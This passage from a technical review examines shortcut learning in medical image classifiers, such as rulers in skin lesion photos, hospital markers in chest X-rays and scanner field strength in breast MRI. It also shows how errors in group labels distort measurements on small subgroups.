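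The artefacts are easy to detect, but none of them correlated strongly with malignancy, so they don't obviously explain the hidden-lesion results. Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. A network might combine several weak cues into a strong one. They think it more likely that the important cues are differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see.

Coloured patches are a stronger cue in other selections from the same archive, where they are associated with benign lesions instead. In *Interpretations Are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) used a larger set of ISIC images in which about half of the benign lesions had a bright patch beside them and none of the cancers did. Many of these pictures come from a study of moles in children, who very rarely have melanoma. The patch therefore identifies the source of the picture, as a hospital's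 side marker does in an X-ray, and does not reflect a doctor's suspicion.

A rule that flags every lesion without a patch would find all the cancers in such a dataset and clear half of the benign lesions, for an AUROC of 0.75. It would be dangerous in use because it would clear a melanoma with a patch next to it, whereas ink next to a mole leads to an unnecessary operation. Rieger and colleagues used the patches to try out a training method. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the family it belongs to as penalising a network for relying on regions that people have judged irrelevant.

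### How much a ruler gives away

The strength of the correlation can be calculated for rulers in the ISIC 2020 dataset, a later release with far more images. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) combined the dataset's diagnoses with the ruler labels from Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei. These are the counts for the paper's training and validation sets together.

| | Melanoma | Benign |
|---|---|---|
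| Ruler | 114 | 3,264 |
| No ruler | 352 | 22,617 |

Rulers appear beside 24% of the melanomas and 13% of the benign lesions. A lesion with a ruler has a 3.4% chance of being a melanoma, compared with 1.5% for one without. That is about double, but both numbers are small. If *a* and *b* are the melanomas with and without a ruler, and *c* and *d* the benign lesions with and without one, the correlation between ruler and diagnosis is

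$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} \approx 0.05 ,$$

where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The invented drain table in the introduction gives 0.78. A rule that flags every lesion with a ruler has an AUROC of 0.56 on these images, hardly better than guessing.

The groups also differ from those in the drain example, where most diseased images had the cue. Here three quarters of the melanomas have no ruler, so most melanomas are misaligned cases. The smallest of the four groups, melanomas with a ruler, is an aligned one.

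Such a cue helps a classifier very little. A classifier that knows only whether there is a ruler does best to answer "benign" for every image, which is right 98% of the time but finds no melanomas. This is one reason to be careful with a worst-group accuracy of 0% on this dataset. For a network that outputs probabilities, using the ruler lowers cross-entropy, the error that classifiers usually minimise in training, by about 1% compared with giving every lesion the same average probability. Much of that gain may disappear once the network can see the lesion, because doctors chose which lesions to measure partly by how they looked.

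Assuming a ruler's presence does not reflect the lesion's appearance, the estimated odds of melanoma should be 2.2 times as high when the picture includes a ruler. A mole with a 16% chance of melanoma without a ruler would have a 30% chance with one. That increase could push some moles over a cut-off, but it is much smaller than many people infer from the ruler story.

All of this is consistent with the large effect of ink that Winkler and colleagues found. Their classifier was trained on a different collection, in which ink may have been much more strongly correlated with melanoma. Networks can also give too much weight to a conspicuous feature, particularly when a diagnosis is rare and the training set has few examples of it.

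### Trap splits

A cue that correlates only weakly with the diagnosis provides a weak test of robustness. If the test images have the same mixture of cues and diagnoses as the training images, a model that uses rulers will do slightly better than one that ignores them. Removing a bias can therefore make a model look worse, as Bissoto and colleagues point out. But a low score doesn't show that the bias has been removed, since a useless model would also score low.

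Their solution was a trap set, which divides the images so that the correlation between artefacts and malignancy is exaggerated in the training images and reversed in the test images. A network that learns to use the artefacts does badly on the test. One that learns only from the lesions should do about equally well however the artefacts are distributed.

Changing how the ISIC 2020 images are split can reverse the correlation between rulers and melanoma from training to testing, without adding or discarding any images. Suppose that a fifth of the melanomas and a fifth of the benign lesions go into the test set. All 114 melanomas with a ruler could go into training, and all the benign lesions with a ruler could go into the test set. Every ruler in training would then indicate melanoma, while in the test set 63% of the benign lesions and none of the melanomas would have a ruler. A rule that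 predicts melanoma whenever a ruler is present would have an AUROC of 0.65 in training and 0.18 in testing, which is much worse than guessing. With the original mixture, its AUROC was 0.56 in both sets.

Bissoto and colleagues applied this idea to their seven artefacts. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) turned it into a scheme with an adjustable level of bias, so that researchers can track a model's performance as the bias increases. The scheme needs no artificial images or manual sorting, but a person or another model must first label the artefacts. The 2020 paper concluded that training methods meant to remove bias were not ready, while the 2022 paper reported gains from such methods when the bias was strong.

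A bad result on a trap set shows that a network will use rulers or ink when they correlate strongly with the diagnosis in the training data, but it can't show that a network trained on the ordinary mixture relies on them to any important extent. Winkler and colleagues' approach is better for testing that, because it takes a trained model and changes only the cue. Trap sets are more useful for comparing training methods, because the correlation must be strong enough for differences between the methods to show.

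### Rulers and a recent foundation model

Nadir and colleagues studied a newer model, BiomedCLIP, which was pretrained on about fifteen million biomedical images with accompanying text. They used it as a frozen encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output. By comparing the output for each image with the average for a few labelled examples, they could detect rulers with an AUROC of 0.81, although the same method reached 0.97 for medical devices in chest X-rays.

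Any effect of the ruler on the melanoma predictions has to be inferred from the classifier's accuracy. In one version of the classifier, the team gave small groups more weight in training, which should have removed most of the benefit of relying on rulers. Its accuracy was 74.8% overall and 58.6% in the worst group. Given the group sizes in the test set, the worst group must be the benign lesions with a ruler, of which the classifier labelled 366 out of 625 as benign. This implies a false alarm rate of about 41% for benign lesions with a ruler and 23% or 24% for those without.

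The ruler comparison resembles the ink experiment, but it uses different lesions with and without the marking. Dermatologists choose which harmless moles to measure, and they probably choose the ones that look most like melanoma. Even a classifier that could not detect rulers might therefore make more mistakes on those moles. To tell whether the rulers or the moles cause the mistakes, researchers would have to add or remove rulers in the same pictures.

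Some failures on skin images may have nothing to do with the artefacts people have thought to label. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on SLICE-3D, a collection of lesion images cropped from whole-body photographs. They then automatically sorted the test images into 15 clusters, using the network's predictions and the features of a general-purpose image model. One cluster contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones. The network classified only 5% of the images in this cluster correctly, so it must have misclassified more than nine in ten of the benign lesions as malignant.

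The clusters matched recorded features of the lesions, such as colour and area, fairly well. But when the team divided the images directly by those features, no group had results nearly as bad. SLICE-3D has no labels for ink or rulers, so the cause of these false alarms is still unknown.

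## Hospital markers and datasets built to link hospital with diagnosis

A hospital can leave traces all over an image, unlike drains, ink and rulers, which are distinct objects. These traces come from its scanners, the way its staff position patients, its image compression and its side markers. Any of these can become a spurious cue when disease rates differ between hospitals.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: all of the NIH's ChestX-ray14, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% are labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Much of the difference is probably real. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines,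 which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

The team trained one DenseNet-121 on each of the two larger collections and a third on both together. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia on test images held out from all three networks.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
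|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The last row looks odd, because the network scored 0.931 on the pooled images but no more than 0.805 on either hospital alone. The explanation lies in the pairs of images that the AUROC compares. In the pooled data, about 73% of them match a pneumonia from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free image from the NIH. A network that ranks all Mount Sinai images above all NIH images gets every such pair right without looking at the lungs. Another 18% of pairs come from Mount Sinai alone and 7% from the NIH alone. In the last 2% the pneumonia is from the NIH, so ranking by hospital gets them wrong. If the network sorts by hospital first and uses the lungs only within each hospital, its score should be

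$$0.73 \cdot 1 + 0.18 \cdot 0.805 + 0.07 \cdot 0.733 + 0.02 \cdot 0 \approx 0.93 ,$$

which is almost exactly what it achieved. Zech and colleagues also scored a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. It reached 0.861.

Something besides training on both hospitals also raises the pooled score. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images reached 0.862 on the pooled images, although it had no NIH images to teach it how the hospitals differ. It may have learned general signs of a very ill inpatient.

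The jointly trained network's score fell from 0.931 internally to 0.815 in Indiana, which the team counts as a failure to generalise. Yet 0.815 was also the highest Indiana score of the three networks. Pooling made the internal score misleading, but there is no sign here that it made the network worse. Only 39 of the Indiana images show pneumonia, so the ranking of the three networks could easily be due to chance.

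### Recognising the hospital

The team trained another network to identify the hospital from the image. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. A further network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error in 6,254 portable X-rays. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model trained and used at one hospital can learn to use the department as a cue for pneumonia.

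The team found the reason only when they looked through the images by hand. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images had distinctive text on them and were stored with inverted colours, so air appeared white.

Heat maps gave some idea of which parts of an image the network used to identify the hospital. The network's last stage divides the image into a grid of 49 cells, and the team calculated how strongly each cell indicated the NIH in 100 NIH images. On average, 36 cells indicated the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such cells. The corners contributed most. In the individual examples the paper shows, the brightest spots are on the metal side marker.

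These maps come from the network that identifies hospitals, so they show that the images contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia classifier used it. Ye and colleagues therefore go beyond this evidence when they give metal tokens as an example of the spurious cue in pneumonia detection. The printed examples also exaggerate the marker's importance, because the team subtracted the average from each map to make only the most influential regions stand out. The grid results suggest that the hospital would still be recognisable with the marker covered, but nobody tested this, and the grid is hard to interpret because each cell draws on pixels well outside its own square.

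### Changing the pneumonia rates

In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia classifier directly. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the pneumonia rate at 5% overall and equal for men and women. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The second column of the table gives the AUROC of a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone, calculated from the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals.

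| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained with equal rates did about as well in Indiana as at its own hospitals. As the difference in rates grew, the networks did better at their own hospitals and worse in Indiana. The improvement is well established, but the decline is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for the lowest Indiana score (0.552 to 0.730) and the highest (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. The published significance tests compare each network's Indiana score with its score at its own hospitals, not with the other networks' Indiana scores.

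### COVID-19 and a complete link

Mount Sinai and the NIH each had at least some patients with the diagnosis and some without it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained classifiers on data without that overlap, taking X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The positives were 408 images that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and the negatives came from ChestX-ray14. Networks trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but their performance fell by half on images from Valencia, Spain.

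The team then trained on the Valencia images, expecting fewer problems because the positive and negative patients came from the same region, but these networks also did badly on outside data. *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* reports that the Valencia negatives came from one hospital between 2009 and 2017, while the positives came from 11 hospitals between February and April 2020, so the two groups overlapped less than their shared region suggested.

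DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for these drops. Simpler models showed similar drops, and so did the original models when the team counted a Valencia patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray.

They also changed the markers themselves, which the pneumonia study did not do. They swapped the side markers on two images, one of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of almost 300 for the infected one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these raised the uninfected patient's odds by more than the marker did, and none lowered the infected patient's odds by as much. This is direct evidence that the classifier responded to the marker, though the figures are for a single pair of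 images.

*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* describes a network that learned to separate COVID-19 images from healthy NIH images. In a test with healthy images from another collection, it flagged 96% of the COVID-19 cases, but its specificity was 0.00, meaning that it also flagged practically every healthy patient. It had apparently learned to recognize NIH images and treated everything else as COVID-19.

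Some differences between sources are simple properties of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to respond to one property at a time. These networks could distinguish positives from negatives by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The check covers only properties that someone thought to test.

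An outside test set doesn't reveal every spurious cue either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in images from new hospitals as well as from the hospitals they were trained on. If such a feature is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, it will raise the classifier's score on the outside test set too.

When source and diagnosis coincide completely, both misaligned groups are empty. Nothing in the training data then favors using the lungs over the source, and methods that give more weight to rare groups have no examples from these groups to weight. Joseph Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that existing remedies do not work in this situation. He and Alex DeGrave recommend that every participating institution supply both positive and negative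 cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

### Building the link on purpose

To compare training methods, researchers also build the link between hospital and diagnosis themselves, much as they did with the trap sets for skin lesions. They start by pooling two sources, such as MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and choose a diagnosis that both label. They then discard images until the hospital predicts the diagnosis at a chosen rate. Here is a training set of 2,000 imaginary X-rays with a rate of 90%:

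| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 100 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 |

A classifier that uses only the hospital, and predicts pneumonia for every image from hospital A and no others, is right on 1,800 of the 2,000 training images, or 90%. The test set has different patients and a different mix of hospital and diagnosis. If the two are unrelated in the test set, the classifier scores 50%. If the link is reversed, so that 90% of the pneumonia cases come from hospital B and 90% of the others from hospital A, it scores 10%. Its worst-group accuracy is zero in all three cases.

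The rarest combination of hospital and diagnosis limits the size of such a dataset. If hospital B has only 50 pneumonia images available for training, and these must make up 10% of the pneumonia cases, the training set can include only 500 pneumonia cases, however many hospital A could supply. A test set that reverses the link between hospital and diagnosis needs additional pneumonia images from hospital B.

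Real classifiers fall somewhere between reading only the hospital and ignoring it. If a share *r* of the test images follows the training link, then

$$\text{accuracy} = r \cdot \text{accuracy}_{\text{aligned}} + (1-r) \cdot \text{accuracy}_{\text{misaligned}} .$$

Two test sets with different values of *r* are therefore enough to work out both accuracies.

### The two versions of CXRMultisite

The best-known dataset of this kind is CXRMultisite. It goes back to Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They took 90% of the pneumonia images from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, with equal numbers of both, and reversed the link in the test set. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 89% on held-out images with the training link and 37% on the reversed set, which is worse than guessing.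 (Their own training method raised the second figure to 61%.)

Putting 89% at *r* = 0.9 and 37% at *r* = 0.1 into the formula gives an accuracy of about 95% on aligned cases and 30% on misaligned ones. A classifier that used only the hospital would get 100% and 0%. The network therefore relied heavily, but not entirely, on the hospital.

Puli and colleagues shrank the X-rays to 32 by 32 pixels, which makes the test harder than a realistic one. Many signs of pneumonia disappear at that size, while differences in overall brightness between two hospitals remain.

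Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, included a much larger version in SubpopBench, a collection of 12 datasets on which they compared 20 training methods. They describe the same proportions, with 90% of the pneumonia patients from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy patients from CheXpert. But they didn't make the two diagnoses equally common, and their published group sizes imply that only about 1.7% of the images show pneumonia. They also split the images at random, so the link between hospital and diagnosis is the same in the test set as in training.

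| | Puli and colleagues | SubpopBench |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 12,446 | 338,134 |
| Share with pneumonia | 50% | about 1.7% |
| Correlation φ between hospital and diagnosis | 0.80 | about 0.33 |
| Test images | 400, link reversed | 39,781, same link |
| Test accuracy of reading only the hospital | 10% | 90% |
| Test accuracy of always answering "no pneumonia" | 50% | about 98% |

These tests are very different, although "90% and 90%" describes both. In the SubpopBench version, about 14% of the images from the hospital that supplies most of the pneumonia cases show pneumonia, compared with 0.2% at the other hospital. As with rulers and melanoma, a classifier that used only the cue would be most accurate if it gave every image the same answer. A low worst-group score on this dataset can therefore reflect how rare the disease is, its link with the hospital, or both.

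The smallest group, pneumonia cases from the hospital that supplies few of them, has 574 training images. A random split leaves roughly 70 such cases in the test set, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Small differences between methods in this group could therefore easily be due to chance.

The published description also seems to contain a mistake. The largest group has 299,089 training images, which must show patients without pneumonia from a single source. CheXpert is too small to supply that many, but MIMIC-CXR is large enough. Most likely, Yang and colleagues swapped the two names and the images without pneumonia come mostly from MIMIC-CXR. The swap would not change the benchmark's arithmetic, but anyone who wants to know which hospital's traces the networks associate with pneumonia would need to check the code.

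### A known dose of an unknown mixture

As with the adjustable trap sets, researchers can raise the strength of a constructed link step by step. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) linked fluid around the lungs with a patient characteristic, sex, in CheXpert images. They varied the strength of the link in training and reversed it in the test set. How much the models relied on the cue depended on the strength of the link.

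Studies of microscope slides of tissue use the same design. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that every large pretrained network it tested was substantially influenced by which medical centre a slide came from. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) tests an extreme case, in which each institution supplies only one diagnosis in training and only the opposite one in the test. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tests the full range of link strengths, measured with Cramér's V, which for a two-by-two table is the absolute value of φ. Varying the strength shows where the networks start to differ, which a single level could not. Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger, but on one set of breast cancer slides, two of the networks (CONCH and KEEP) lost little accuracy even under a strong link.

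The dose is known, but it is a dose of many things at once. At Mount Sinai the patients were on average 16 years older than at the NIH, and they differed in how ill they were as well as in the machines and markers used on them. Puli and colleagues tried to remove some of the hospital's traces by cutting off the border of each X-ray, where there is little or no lung. Accuracy on the reversed test set was 39%, against 37% with the border. Whatever the network was using, enough of it was left in the middle of the picture. A test of this kind can show that a method reduces reliance on the hospital as a whole, but not which cue it has dealt with. (Some of what the hospital reveals, such as how ill its patients tend to be, may even be legitimate information.)

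The same label can also mean different things at different hospitals. Zech and colleagues labelled the Mount Sinai reports with different software, which counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. They give this as one reason for the 34.2% prevalence there. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were labelled with more similar software, but different radiologists wrote the reports, and radiologists differ in how readily they mention a diagnosis they can't rule out. If one hospital's "pneumonia" label includes many doubtful cases, a classifier that looks only at the lungs will seem to fail in that group.

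A model is also unlikely to encounter a reversed link in practice. At a hospital outside its training data, the old cues will mostly be missing or unfamiliar, as in Indiana, where the network with the most lopsided training still scored 0.641. An accuracy of 37% on a reversed test set therefore doesn't predict performance in a real clinic.

### Field strength and orientation in breast MRI

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) avoid the labelling problem in *SpurBreast* by using data from only one hospital. They used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients from Duke University. Each scan has about 250 slices, and the network must predict whether a slice contains the tumour. The team left out the slices next to a tumour because their labels would be doubtful.

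The Duke data include more than 100 features of the patients, scanners and tumours. The team made one feature at a time correlate perfectly with the label in the training and validation sets. For magnetic field strength, for example, every tumour slice in those sets came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every tumour-free slice from a 3-tesla scanner. The test set was a random selection of patients without any such correlation. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

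| Feature linked with the label | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (three sizes of training set) | 0.71–0.76 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopause | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Vertical orientation | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Even a complete link between a feature and the diagnosis did little damage when the feature was hard for the network to detect. A patient's future surgery or menopausal status leaves only faint traces in a single slice, and the network apparently learned to detect the tumour more easily. When field strength was linked to the diagnosis, the network made almost no use of the tumour, although Won and colleagues say that people can't tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye. They repeated the field-strength and orientation experiments ten times with different patients. Each time, validation accuracy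 reached about 100% within the first few rounds of training, while test accuracy stayed near 50%. The danger of a cue therefore depends both on how easily the network can detect it and on the strength of its correlation with the diagnosis, which is all that φ or a 90% rate describes.

The orientation cue is less natural than the field-strength cue. The researchers created it by flipping some images upside down while preparing the training data, so it is closer to a pasted background than to anything that happens in a hospital. The network detected the tumour in only about 4% of the test slices that contained one, if the columns headed "positive predictive value" and "negative predictive value" actually give sensitivity and specificity, as the arithmetic suggests. Such a low figure would make sense if none of the test images were flipped, because they would then all have the orientation paired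 with "no tumour" in training.

Because both links are complete, the training sets, like the early COVID-19 collections, contain no misaligned cases. Anyone using SpurBreast to compare methods that give more weight to rare groups will first have to put some misaligned cases back.

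## How images get their group labels

Researchers can usually get an image's hospital or scanner from the archive or the image file. To label a chest drain, an ink mark or a ruler, a person or a program has to examine the image. Radiologists' time is expensive, so many group labels now come from students, report text or other neural networks. These cheaper labels cover more images, but few have an error rate measured on the kind of images they are used for.

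### Labels made by hand

Labels from a radiologist are the most expensive. For ChestX-ray14 test images, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used drain labels supplied by Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the radiologist who led the 2020 study of hidden stratification. They had no such labels for CheXpert, so two data science students with no experience of medical images labelled the drains. The students learned to recognise drains from a pictorial guide to intensive care tubes and a British guideline on treating pneumothorax. They labelled frontal X-rays independently, discussed their disagreements, and discarded any image on which they still disagreed. They continued until they had 300 pneumothorax images with a drain.

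Discarding the disputed images makes the labels more reliable, but it also changes the test, because the drains that remain are easier for both students and networks to see than the average drain on a ward. Two beginners are most likely to disagree about a drain that lies behind the heart or barely enters the image.

NEATX (Non-Expert Annotations of Tubes in X-rays) is a larger set of non-expert labels. Cheplygina and colleagues marked chest drains in about 3,500 ChestX-ray14 images and four types of tube in 1,000 images from PadChest, the Spanish collection. Pedersen and colleagues used the drain labels to study MedCLIP and counted 3,709 of them, covering 70% of the pneumothorax images in ChestX-ray14.

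The NEATX team compared its labels with those of experts and found "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement. These are the usual names for ranges of Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of images on which the two annotators agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each annotator finds a drain in 63% of the images, the share among pneumothorax images in the official ChestX-ray14 test set. Chance agreement is then 53%. The annotators would disagree on 19% to 28% of the images if their agreement were moderate (a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60), and on fewer than 10% if it were almost perfect (above 0.80).

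For the SIIM-ACR dataset, Kina and Petersen used drain labels that Khaled Saab and colleagues had made for an earlier study of training methods. Some training and validation images have no drain label and so belong to no group. Kina and Petersen give no error rate for the labels. Nadir and colleagues likewise reused Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's ruler labels for 32,692 skin lesion images from ISIC 2020.

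### Labels for the diseased images only

NEATX and the CheXpert labels that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues released cover only images with pneumothorax. Starting with these images makes sense for finding many drains quickly, but it leaves two of the four groups, those without pneumothorax, unlabeled. Researchers can compare a network's sensitivity with and without a drain, but they can't count its false alarms among patients who have a drain and no pneumothorax. They also can't train with a method that needs labels for all four groups.

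The usual solution is to train a second network, called a detector, to recognise drains from the labelled images and then use it to label the rest. A detector trained on NEATX learns only from images labelled as pneumothorax. In these images, the absence of a drain often means that the collapsed lung hasn't been treated yet, so the detector could partly learn to tell treated lungs from untreated ones. That would make it more accurate on other pneumothorax images but less accurate on images without pneumothorax. Testing on NEATX can't reveal this problem, because it has no images without pneumothorax.

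### Report text as a starting point

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a way to get drain labels without anyone marking images. Radiologists listed the terms for the relevant tubes, and the team searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for them with RadGraph, a program that extracts findings and the relations between them from radiology reports. The team used the matches as labels to train a DenseNet-121 to detect drains, then ran this detector on ChestX-ray14.

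Errors can enter at each stage. A radiologist may not mention a drain that has been in place for days. A report that a chest tube has been removed still contains the term "chest tube", although the image shows no tube. The detector was also trained on X-rays from one hospital but labelled X-rays from another.

The paper gives no error rate for the detector. Its main evidence for the labels is that a pneumothorax network scored 0.94 on images with drains and 0.74 on those without, close to the 2020 result. Random labelling errors would have narrowed this gap, so the labels must contain real information. But the detector's errors aren't random, because it will tend to miss faint drains and put those images in the "no drain" group. If the pneumothorax network also misses faint drains, they don't help it, so mislabelling these images could make the gap look wider than it is.

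### Detectors trained on a few hundred or a few thousand images

Kina and Petersen trained their CheXpert detector on the students' labels. It had an AUROC of 0.84 on a balanced test set of 60 images, which is so few that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.94. To allow for the detector's errors, they kept only images that scored below the 10th percentile or above the 90th percentile of scores on a validation set.

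How well this works depends on how common drains are. Suppose the scores of images with and without a drain follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.84. If half of all images have a drain, about 6% of the images in the top tenth would have none. If only a quarter have one, which is closer to the rate in CheXpert, 22% would have none. At that rate, only 1% to 2% of the images in the bottom tenth would have a drain.

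Kina and Petersen also kept one image per patient, preferring pneumothorax images and misaligned ones. This keeps more of the scarce cases, but it also favours labelling errors, because an X-ray with neither a drain nor a pneumothorax is classed as misaligned if the detector wrongly marks a drain on it.

Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) report a much better drain detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*. In their system, a doctor describes the model they want, and a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs its own programs) develops it. One doctor warned that drains might mislead a pneumothorax classifier, and the agent proposed training a drain detector on NEATX. Training took 30 minutes on one graphics card. On held-out NEATX images, the detector found every drain and had an accuracy of 97.1%.

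The detector missed no drains, so all its errors were false alarms. The agent had set a very low cut-off score of 0.05 to avoid missing drains. If 63% of the held-out images had a drain, the detector wrongly marked about 8% of those without one. In a population where 13% of patients have a drain, as among the patients without pneumothorax in Munich, a false alarm rate of 8% would mean that about a third of the images marked as having a drain don't have one.

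The real rate could be better or worse, because the held-out images all came from patients labelled with pneumothorax. Zhao and colleagues applied the detector to the rest of ChestX-ray14 and to five other collections with about 210,000 images in total, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced some noise. Their scores for drain-free patients in the outside collections therefore depend on the same detector that guided the training. If it regularly mistakes some other tube for a drain, that error will affect both the training and the evaluation.

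### Forty labelled images

Nadir and colleagues need far fewer labels and no detector training. An expert picks 20 images with the cue and 20 without it, divided equally between diseased and healthy patients. The frozen encoder BiomedCLIP turns each image into a list of numbers *z*. The average of the 20 lists for one value *s* of the cue is its prototype, and a new image gets the label of the prototype it resembles more:

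$$\mu_s = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} z_i^{(s)}, \qquad \hat{s}(x) = \arg\max_{s}\, \cos\big(z(x), \mu_s\big) .$$

The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The equal division between diagnoses matters because if all the example images with a device also showed a pneumothorax, the prototype would partly represent the disease.

The AUROC was 0.95 for the backgrounds in Waterbirds, 0.97 for medical devices in CheXpert and 0.81 for rulers in ISIC 2020. On Waterbirds, labelling more than ten images per group made little difference. Rulers may be harder to detect because they are often just a row of fine marks at the edge of the picture, whereas X-rays of patients with medical devices tend to look different in other ways too.

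An AUROC of 0.81 leaves many wrong labels when the cue is uncommon. Rulers appear in 13% of the ISIC training and validation images, and the prototypes marked rulers in 17%. Assuming the same two bell curves as before, only about 40% of the images marked as having a ruler would have one.

### How a 5% error swamps a small group

The misaligned groups are usually small, which makes them very sensitive to labelling errors. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pneumothorax images, 200 (2%) have no drain. A detector mislabels 5% of the images with a drain and 5% of those without. It correctly marks 190 of the 200 as drain-free, but it also marks 490 of the other 9,800 as drain-free. The group meant to contain untreated patients then has 680 images, and 72% of them show a drain.

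If the group makes up a share *s* of its class and the error rate is *e*, the share of correctly labelled images among those assigned to it is

$$\frac{s(1-e)}{s(1-e) + (1-s)\,e} .$$

If a group makes up 2% of its class and the labeling error rate is 5%, 28% of the images labeled as belonging to the group actually do. Raising that share to 90% would require an error rate of about 0.2%. For a group that makes up half of its class, the share is 95% even with a 5% error rate.

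Such a mixture can hide most of a failure. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of the pneumothoraces with a drain and 30% of those without one. In the contaminated group, where 72% of the pneumothoraces have a drain despite their label, its measured accuracy would be 0.28 × 30% + 0.72 × 95%, or about 77%. Anyone relying on the detector's labels would conclude that the classifier works reasonably well without drains.

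The training and validation data that Nadir and colleagues took from CheXpert show the same effect. The table compares group sizes based on the dataset's device labels with those based on the prototypes.

| Group | Dataset's labels | Prototype labels |
|---|---|---|
| No finding, no device | 17,271 | 17,148 |
| No finding, device | 221 | 344 |
| Pneumothorax, no device | 690 | 307 |
| Pneumothorax, device | 16,018 | 16,401 |

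Even if the prototypes found all 221 healthy patients with a device, at least 123 of the 344 images in that group (36%) don't belong there. At least 383 of the 690 pneumothoraces without a device (56%) ended up in the wrong group. Disagreement on only 1.5% of all the images is enough to produce these differences. Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the dataset's device labels, which are based on report text, since a radiologist may not have mentioned every device. Nadir and colleagues used the dataset's labels for the test set and made the groups within each diagnosis similar in size, so the problem mainly affects their training and model selection.

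### An audit of the drain labels in ChestX-ray14

Pedersen and colleagues' MedCLIP test used drain labels from NEATX for the images with pneumothorax and labels from Sourget and colleagues' detector for the rest.

| ChestX-ray14 test images | Drain | No drain | Share with a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (labelled by people) | 1,692 | 973 | 63% |
| No pneumothorax (labelled by the detector) | 10,494 | 12,437 | 46% |

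It is hard to believe that nearly half of the patients without a pneumothorax had a chest drain. In CheXpert, the share was 23% for men and 15% for women. Part of the difference may be real, because the official test set contains unusually ill patients. It holds 23% of the dataset's images but half of its pneumothorax images, and patients often keep their drain for a while after the air from a pneumothorax has gone.

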